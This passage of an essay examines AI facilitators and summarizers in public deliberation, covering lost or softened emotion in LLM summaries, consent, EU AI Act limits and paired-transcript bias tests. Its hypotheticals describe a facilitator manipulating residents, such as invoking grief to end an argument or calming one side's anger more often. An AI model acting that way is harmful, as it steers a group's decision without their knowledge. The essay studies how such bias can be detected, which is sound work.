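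The developers have since defended the design. They accept that participants don't interact and that this may reduce trust and empathy. But they argue that people may be more candid when nobody can judge them, and that a machine can include far more people than a meeting can. In their surveys, participants mostly felt they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The developers also see the statements as material for further discussion. A statement could even set out what a group disagrees about.

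The critics seem right about the experiments, and the defence works best if the participants go on to talk. Listeners in the mock-jury experiments penalized a woman for her anger, and she would avoid that penalty by writing privately to a machine. But her neighbours would never hear her story, so they couldn't ask about the night on the road or tell her that something similar had happened to them.

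Feelings may fade further in very large groups. For 1,000 people, the developers suggest writing statements for 100 tables of ten, combining these into statements for ten clusters, and then into one. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tracks the emotions in texts passed from one LLM to another over 100 steps. Texts that began with strong disgust scored 5.0 for disgust, 3.98 for anger and 1.36 for hope. By the end, disgust had fallen to 1.57 and anger to 1.39, while hope had risen to 2.95. Three levels of summary would presumably change a text much less than 100 steps. Still, a drift from anger towards hope would benefit an authority with an unpopular plan by making the opposition look weaker.

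### Summaries of unpopular views

An angry complaint often comes from a minority, so it also matters how well summaries cover minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing this. 3,000 Americans each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions about technology, social media or public policy, and LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how well it suited policymakers.

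The researchers used the ratings to train a small model that predicts how someone with a particular opinion would rate a summary, then used it to compare 18 LLMs. For two of the questions, they also collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans' views. On tariffs, the summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Between randomly chosen groups, the gap was at most 0.002.

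These gaps are small, and their exact size is uncertain because the model's predictions correlated only about 0.48 with human ratings. But the summaries represented the self-described minority less well whichever LLM wrote them.

DeliberationBank measured viewpoints, not emotion. Its neutrality scale might even penalize a summary for recording emotion faithfully, since a rater could easily see the word "furious" as biased. A summary can also cover a person's topic but miss the feeling. One person who reported holding a minority view wrote about discussing PTSD with an AI and feeling "alone and unsupported". A summary that listed emotional support among the uses of AI would leave out that loneliness.

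A real consultation in Canada had a similar problem. More than 11,300 people took part in October 2025 and gave over 64,600 responses, according to *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a report by the country's innovation ministry, ISED. The ministry used survey software and four LLMs to find common themes. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes the ministry as saying that the report contains both direct and paraphrased LLM output, and that human reviewers had checked the analysis.

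*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audited the official summaries of two topics, education and public trust, which drew 5,253 responses from 2,861 people. The audit compares the meaning of each response with that of the summary's sentences and gives the response a high coverage score if they match closely.

In the first version of the audit, from April 2026, the official summaries did worse than a random baseline. According to the abstract of the latest version, which The Living Library reproduces, they had higher average coverage than random text of the same length, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the model used to compare meanings. Low coverage was still concentrated in certain kinds of response, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight.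 Mahajan also made summaries of the same length by extracting text from the responses. These had better coverage, including of the responses that were hardest to cover, so the ministry could have represented its critics better without writing longer summaries.

This audit didn't measure emotion either. The closest it came was in the April version, which checked 40 concepts that appeared in both the responses and the summaries. Nine were softer in the summaries, mostly those about urgency, opposition or risk.

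Others have made similar complaints about the ministry's work. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* found the public divided between AI's economic promise and its risks. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, thought the government's summary of 32 expert reports had softened direct advice into "government-speak" and created an "illusion of consensus". Geist based this view partly on summaries of the same reports by ChatGPT and Perplexity. If those summaries were more direct, the softening may have come from the government's instructions or editing as much as from the use of AI.

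### Turning a story into an argument

Sharoff suggests that LLMs could help by converting emotional or personal stories into structured arguments. Sharoff thinks storytelling helps people understand each other, but that official forums often favour formal reasoning and may ignore people who don't use it. Converting the stories would make "the emotional force of lived experience legible in institutional contexts". It could particularly help migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities, whom officials may overlook because of how they write.

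An LLM might convert the woman's testimony into this:

1. The ward had no midwife on the night she needed one.
2. The drive to the other hospital was dangerous.
3. If the ward closes, every family in the town will have to make that drive.
4. Therefore, the authority should keep the ward open.

An official can answer this version line by line, and it would probably survive further summarizing better than the original. In the April version of Mahajan's audit, very short responses got less coverage than others, while responses with assertive language got more. Someone who writes only "Nobody has answered for this" has a legitimate complaint but is at a disadvantage on both counts if the summarizer doesn't recognize it as a demand.

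But the woman didn't say the third or fourth line. She asked for an explanation before the authority closed anything, and the argument leaves out that request because it doesn't directly answer whether to close the ward. Her story could even support closure, since a ward that sometimes has no midwife is dangerous too. When an LLM has to supply a conclusion, it may produce one the speaker never reached.

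Turning what she said into a four-line argument also hides that she was there, since a campaigner who has never been to the town could make the same argument. It removes her anger too, and with it the implication that somebody did wrong. Theorists disagree about whether a feeling has to become a reason before it can count, but even those who think it does would want the reason to be her own.

Conversion therefore seems useful as an addition to the story but not a replacement. The authority could receive her own words with the argument beneath them, if she had approved both. The authority could also make its own documents easier to read. Sharoff reports that 92 to 96% of the sentences in a sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Simplifying such sentences would help people take part without changing anything they had said.

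### Three summaries of the same testimony

A summarizer can be judged by whether a reader who wasn't at the meeting could tell who felt something, what it was about, how strong it was, how many people shared it, and what claim it supports. Suppose that two other residents said they were angry about the missing midwife too. The man with the budget figures said he was more afraid of what the ward costs the town, and the other eight didn't say how they felt. The summarizer could write a stripped account:

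> Residents raised concerns about staffing and travel times.

It could write a faithful one:

> One resident said she rang the ward and there was no midwife. She set out for the other hospital, and the birth went wrong on the road. She is furious that nobody from the authority has explained this to her, and wants them to do so before any ward closure. Two others said they were angry about it too. One said he was more afraid of what the ward costs the town. The other eight did not say how they felt.

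Or it could write an inflated one:

> In harrowing testimony, a traumatised mother relived the night the authority abandoned her. The community is outraged and heartbroken, and fears that closing the ward will cost lives.

| | Stripped | Faithful | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who felt it? | Unclear | One resident, then two more | A mother and "the community" |
| About what? | Staffing and travel in general | The missing midwife and the lack of an explanation | Abandonment by the authority, and future deaths |
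| How strongly? | "Concerns" | "Furious", which is her own word | "Traumatised", "outraged" and "heartbroken", none of which she said |
| How many shared it? | Unclear | Three of twelve said they were angry, and eight didn't say | Apparently everyone |
| What claim does it support? | None in particular | The authority should explain before it closes the ward | Closure will kill people |

The stripped version contains nothing false, but the authority could respond to it by just sending a bus timetable. The inflated version could easily hurt the woman, even though it might seem to help her. An official who discovers that only three residents said they were angry may stop believing the rest of the account, including the part about the midwife. The inflated version also presents the authority's guilt as a fact, which the residents haven't established.

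The faithful version attributes the story to her and doesn't claim that her anger is justified. If somebody has checked the staff rota, the summarizer should add what it shows. The summary should record the man's fear with the same care, including what he is afraid will happen and whether anyone shares that fear. Otherwise it could steer the authority, as uneven restatements can steer a group. It should also count the eight who didn't say how they felt, because a reader might otherwise assume that they agreed with the angry residents or didn't care.

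The main drawback of the faithful version is its length, which is about ten times that of the stripped one. This is manageable for twelve people, but 80 words for each of Canada's 11,300 participants would be about 900,000 words. For a large consultation, a summarizer could instead report roughly how many people expressed anger or fear about each complaint and quote a few of them. The counts would depend on affect detection, so they need a stated margin of error. The quotations are more dependable, and Mahajan's results suggest that extracts from what people wrote can represent a consultation well without taking up more space.

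### Letting the speaker check

The woman knows better than the summarizer what she felt, so she should see the passage about her before the authority does. The summarizer could send it to her privately, with each part linked to the transcript sentence it relies on. The system has to get these links right, which the AI in the school-zoning project often failed to do.

A general question such as "Are you happy with this?" invites a polite yes. It would be better to ask about each part separately:

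- Is "furious" the right word, or would you use another?
- Is it about the missing midwife, the lack of an explanation, or something else?
- Have we described correctly what you want the authority to do?
- Is there anything here that you don't want the authority to read?

When a summary describes a participant's feelings, she should be able to correct the wording, replace it with her own, or remove the passage. This gives her more control than the critique stage of the Habermas Machine, where a participant can object to a statement but the group's rankings decide whether the objection succeeds. A vote makes sense for a statement by the whole group, but much less for a sentence about what one person felt.

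She should control only her own part of the summary. She can't change "two others said they were angry" to "everyone was angry", because the others have the right to check what the summarizer wrote about them. If she adds a fact she didn't mention at the meeting, the summarizer should mark it as a later addition, since nobody had the chance to question it. If she was furious that night but is calmer a week later, the record can include both.

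Once each resident has approved their own passage, all twelve should also see the full draft and be able to object to its order and emphasis. Each might have approved their own part of a summary that puts the budget on the first page and the missing midwife in an appendix. If the residents can't agree, the summarizer can add a note saying who objected and why.

Some people won't reply, and they may be the ones with the least time or the least confidence in writing. The summarizer shouldn't treat silence as approval. If the woman had agreed beforehand that the authority could read her words, the summarizer could quote them directly and note that she hadn't checked the passage. "I'm furious. Nobody from the authority has ever explained it to me" is short enough to include in full.

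## Consent, rules and tests for bias

The woman at the maternity-ward meeting can correct how a summary describes her only after the meeting, when the facilitator may already have scored her anger or tried to lower it. An organizer can ask for her permission beforehand, but permission covers less than it seems to. EU law and the AI companies' own rules also set some limits. Finding out whether a facilitator calms one side more often than the other requires a test, because none of these safeguards would detect this.

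### Three things to agree to

A resident who accepts an invitation to a meeting "with an AI facilitator" has agreed that software will call on speakers and restate what they say. She might be surprised to learn that it was also estimating how angry she was, and more surprised that it used the estimate to decide when to suggest a break. An organizer should therefore ask about each of these separately:

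- **The facilitator:** "Will you take part in a meeting that an AI system runs?"
- **Inferring emotion:** "May the system estimate what you feel from your messages? Nobody else will see the estimates."
- **Influencing emotion:** "If your messages get heated, may the system privately suggest that you pause or reword them?"

Someone who says no to the first question should get a human facilitator, or at least a way to contribute in writing. Saying no to the others should not put anyone at a disadvantage. In a text chat, the system can leave one person's messages out of its estimates. A microphone in the middle of a table picks up everybody, so a single refusal should switch off voice detection for the whole group. The organizer should ask in private, so that nobody has to refuse in front of the neighbours.

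Consent works best for things that mainly affect the person who gives it, such as help rewording her own messages. A majority can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

Consent means little when refusing is risky. A junior member of a hiring committee may agree to emotion detection because the head of department has already agreed.

The hardest limit on consent is that participants cannot give it for people outside the room. Suppose all twelve residents tell the facilitator to do whatever it takes to get them to agree by nine o'clock. They have all consented, so perhaps the facilitator wrongs none of them by hurrying them along. But they are making a recommendation for a whole town, including a pregnant woman down the road who has not consented. They cannot waive her complaint about a badly made decision.

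### Would the method survive being explained?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. A facilitator can apply this test by asking whether it could explain its method to the group and still use it. For example, it could tell the group that it restates each complaint and asks whether it has understood, and keep doing so. But if it said that it mentions the family's grief when it wants people to stop arguing about who knew what, it could no longer use that method.

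The test is easy to apply and catches many problems, but a method can pass it and still distort a decision. Suppose the facilitator announces, "I'll read back every figure that anyone proposes, so that no suggestion gets lost." The residents would probably approve. Yet in the charity experiment, repeating people's proposals may have been what moved money away from one charity. Even when the facilitator is open about its method, the residents can't object to an effect they haven't heard about. A fuller explanation would include the method's effects in trials, which the developer would have to run first.

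A group can also reject a fair method. If the facilitator explains that it will privately ask quiet members for their views before any vote, residents who are about to win may call this a waste of time. It helps to explain the rules at the start, before people know which side they will be on or whether it will be the majority. The facilitator then doesn't need to announce each use of a rule, which would defeat the purpose of asking a quiet resident privately.

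### Disclosure can keep people away

Telling people about an AI facilitator may make some of them less interested in taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, from a set of twelve that included summarizing, fact-checking and watching for disruption. The descriptions randomly assigned three of the tasks to an AI and three to humans. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

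When an AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower, against an average of 3.95, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. Both effects are small, roughly 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People were especially wary of AI for summarizing and organizing arguments, which researchers tend to regard as its most promising use. They rated AI and humans about the same for fact-checking.

The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky, and there was little or no penalty among those who thought it benefited society. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new divide in who takes part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a town is sceptical of AI and that 4% of invited people normally accept. If the sceptics' rate falls to 3%, they will make up 43% of the volunteers. An assembly that holds a second lottery to balance age and gender could also balance attitudes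 to AI, though the people who distrust AI most would still be missing.

The survey measured stated interest in an imaginary event, not attendance, and it didn't mention emotion detection, which might put people off more. Experience may also change people's minds, since most participants in the charity experiment who had tried an AI facilitator preferred having one. Even if disclosure lowers attendance, that is a poor reason for secrecy, because people who would have stayed away had they known about the AI haven't consented to it.

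### What EU law covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans manipulation only in serious cases. A system breaks the ban in Article 5 if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or a group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
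3. The person or group makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban explicitly covers groups and doesn't require intent, so it could apply to a facilitator, but it rarely would. A facilitator that ended the argument about the midwife by mentioning grief might meet the first two conditions. But a regulator would also have to show that the residents would otherwise have decided differently, and that significant harm was likely to follow. If the vote were about a new park bench, the same tactic would be legal under this article because significant harm would be unlikely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a chatbot's provider to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before releasing it. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach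 €35 million or 7% of a company's annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The Act is stricter about work and education, where it bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields explains that the main aim is to protect people from intrusive and discriminatory results where there is an imbalance of power. Presumably for this reason, the ban has no exception for consent, and the junior member of the hiring committee can't make voice detection legal by agreeing to it.

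However, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inference from written text as outside the ban, but HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that inference from keystrokes is covered. So a facilitator may not use a colleague's keystrokes to tell a hiring committee's chair that the colleague is angry, but it may score the anger in the text of every message the colleague sends, subject to data protection law and any other applicable law.

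The distinction between words and tone of voice has some merit, since people choose their words more deliberately. But a mistaken label does the same damage whether it is based on words or tone, and an employee may mind both kinds of scoring equally.

The boundary is harder to apply to speech. If the LLM receives only a transcript of the discussion, its guesses about emotion presumably count as coming from text. A model that processes the audio directly can also use tone of voice, which would probably bring it under the rules on biometric data. Developers who want to avoid those rules should not give the model audio.

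As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out, the Act doesn't ban all emotion recognition. At a residents' meeting, which is neither work nor education, biometric emotion recognition counts as "high-risk", a category that brings requirements such as risk management and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give some useful examples:

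- A system that screens the voices, faces and movements of a concert audience to judge its mood is high-risk, because it reads individuals to do so. A facilitator that took the temperature of a room from people's voices would probably be high-risk too.
- Calling the result an "angry attitude" instead of an emotion makes no difference.
- Noticing a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer what the speaker feels.

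So a facilitator could still notice that one person is speaking over everybody else and offer the others a turn.

Since August 2026, anyone using an emotion recognition system has also had to inform the people exposed to it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), they must do this no later than the first exposure, and the duty applies even if the system only analyses a recording afterwards. The Act doesn't require them to explain why they are using the system, although data protection law may. Informing people doesn't make an unlawful use lawful. A sign on the hall door could satisfy this duty, but it would fall far short of asking the residents three questions and accepting their answers.

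Two other disclosure duties apply even to systems that do not infer emotion. Providers must design an interactive system so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If the health authority publishes an AI-written summary to inform the public about the ward, it must label the text as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

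In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It postponed the high-risk requirements, which had been due in August 2026, but did not change the bans on manipulation and emotion recognition.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
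| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

A public authority that buys an emotion recognition system before the last of these dates may have until August 2030 to comply. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

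### What the AI companies tell their models

For a facilitator that reads only text, the rules that AI companies write for their models may matter more than the Act. In the January 2026 version of its rules for Claude, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and never to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass anyone's rational agency. Anthropic also includes a version of Kant's test, which is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself, and compares its role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant.

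In the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation and selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints as steering. When people disagree about a topic, the model should present each significant view in its strongest form and give it attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. Both companies revise these documents, so developers should check the latest text.

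These rules are sensible, and Anthropic's would forbid the remark about grief because, though accurate, it is irrelevant to who knew what. But both companies wrote their rules mainly for conversations between a model and one user, and the rules leave open some questions that groups raise.

One question is what to do when users' interests conflict. Anthropic tells Claude not to manipulate users against their interests, whatever the business deploying it wants. But among the twelve residents, almost anything that helps the woman's case hurts the man's. Suppose he privately asks the facilitator to make his next message more moving. This would be an ordinary request to a writing assistant, but a facilitator that agreed would be working for one side, unless it had offered everyone the same help.

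It also matters who instructs the AI. Anthropic allows for several users at once and lets the business or organization deploying Claude decide how much authority each has. If the health authority runs the meeting, it could give its own officials more say over the agenda than it gives residents, even though it wrote the proposal to close the ward.

The rules also leave open what balance means over a whole meeting. A facilitator could invite stories only from opponents of closure, and each story could still be accurate and relevant. OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis comes closer to covering this, but the facilitator may be acting out of habit rather than pursuing an agenda. Giving views attention in proportion to their acceptance is reasonable in an answer about climate science, but in a meeting it could mean restating the majority's fears more often because more people share them.

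An organizer can use the facilitator's instructions to fill some of these gaps. For example, the instructions could state that no request from a resident or the authority may change how the facilitator treats anyone else's emotions. The organizer would have to measure whether the model follows such an instruction.

### Paired transcripts

Nobody requires a developer to measure this. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, notes that there is no established international standard or certification for AI tools in deliberation. Weinberg wants independent testers to check that AI summaries protect dissenting and uncommon views as well as human summaries do, and would disqualify any tool that fails. A similar test could check how a facilitator treats anger:

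1. Write the beginning of a meeting, ending with an angry message.
2. Write a second version in which the same anger supports the opposite position.
3. Give each version to the facilitator in a fresh session and save its reply. Then have the summarizer write up each version.
4. Remove any words that reveal the speaker's position, and have people mark whether each reply acknowledges the anger, whether it tries to calm it, and whether the summary leaves it out.

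Step 2 is the difficult one, because changing someone's position usually changes what they are angry about. The missing midwife example works well because the same anger can reasonably lead to either conclusion. "I'm furious that there was no midwife that night. The ward has to stay open, with proper staff" can become "I'm furious that there was no midwife that night. The ward has to close."

Suppose a developer writes 200 such pairs, each about a different meeting, and gets these invented results:

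| What happened to the anger | Speaker against closure | Speaker for closure | Difference, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facilitator acknowledged it | 142 (71%) | 146 (73%) | −2 (−9 to +5) |
| The facilitator tried to calm it | 64 (32%) | 46 (23%) | +9 (+2 to +16) |
| The summary left it out | 70 (35%) | 58 (29%) | +6 (−1 to +13) |

The calming result is the most worrying. The facilitator calmed both speakers or neither in 150 of the 200 pairs, only the opponent of closure in 34, and only the supporter in 16. The difference is (34 − 16) / 200, or 9 percentage points. Its standard error is the square root of 50 − 18²/200, divided by 200, which is about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way.

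If the facilitator were even-handed, each of those 50 unequal pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 16 would happen about 1.5% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence of bias, but the developer made three comparisons, and each could have produced a false alarm. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by three, giving 1.7%, so the result is only just significant. The developer should repeat the test with new pairs before deciding that the bias is real.

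The omissions are harder to interpret. The summarizer may drop opponents' anger 13 points more often, or it may be slightly biased the other way, so reporting "no bias found" would be a mistake. If the system treats about a quarter of pairs unequally, a test would need roughly 2,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. Software can run that many overnight, but people would still have to write the pairs and mark a good share of the replies. Repeating the same 20 pairs a hundred times would show only how the facilitator handles those 20 meetings.

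The developer can also vary whether the angry speaker belongs to the majority or the minority, since a facilitator designed to seek agreement may treat dissenters' anger as a bigger obstacle. Or the same message could come from a man and a woman, or appear in two dialects. Invented transcripts have a legal advantage, because the European Union's amended rules let a developer use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin, to look for bias only when synthetic or anonymized data wouldn't be enough. But invented speech can be a caricature, so people who speak a dialect should write or check the messages in it.

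A facilitator can pass the test and still be bad, since one that told every angry person to calm down would have a difference of zero. The developer should therefore look at the percentages in each column as well as the gap between them, and ask whether telling a third of angry speakers to calm down is too much for either side.

### Groups with and without the facilitator

Paired transcripts show how a facilitator treats people, but not whether that treatment changes what they decide. Residents might ignore the facilitator's attempts to calm the woman, or take her side because of them. To find out, a developer would have to randomly assign real groups to meet with or without the facilitator, give them the same question and information, and compare their decisions.

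Suppose 58 of 100 groups that use the facilitator recommend closure, compared with 47 of 100 groups that don't use it. The difference is 11 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +25. The facilitator may have had a large effect or none, even in a study of 2,400 people, with twelve in each group. Private ratings before and after the meeting would reveal more with the same number of groups.

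Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the facilitator was unfair, because the facilitator might have got people to share figures that really do favour closure. To check, researchers could run the meetings on two proposals, one where most of the angry testimony opposes the change and one where most of it supports it. If the facilitator pushes both decisions away from the angry side, the cause is probably how it handles anger. A third set of groups with a human facilitator would also be useful, since having no facilitator isn't neutral either.

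The two tests can give different results. A facilitator could treat both sides' anger identically and still influence decisions, for instance by repeating some people's figures more often than others'. It could also calm one side more often without detectably affecting the vote, which would still be unfair to that side and a reason to fix the facilitator.

The organizer should tell the residents the test results, good or bad, before asking for their consent. Residents can understand a statement like "In trials, this system asked angry opponents of a proposal to slow down more often than angry supporters," and they may well decide they would rather have a human facilitator.
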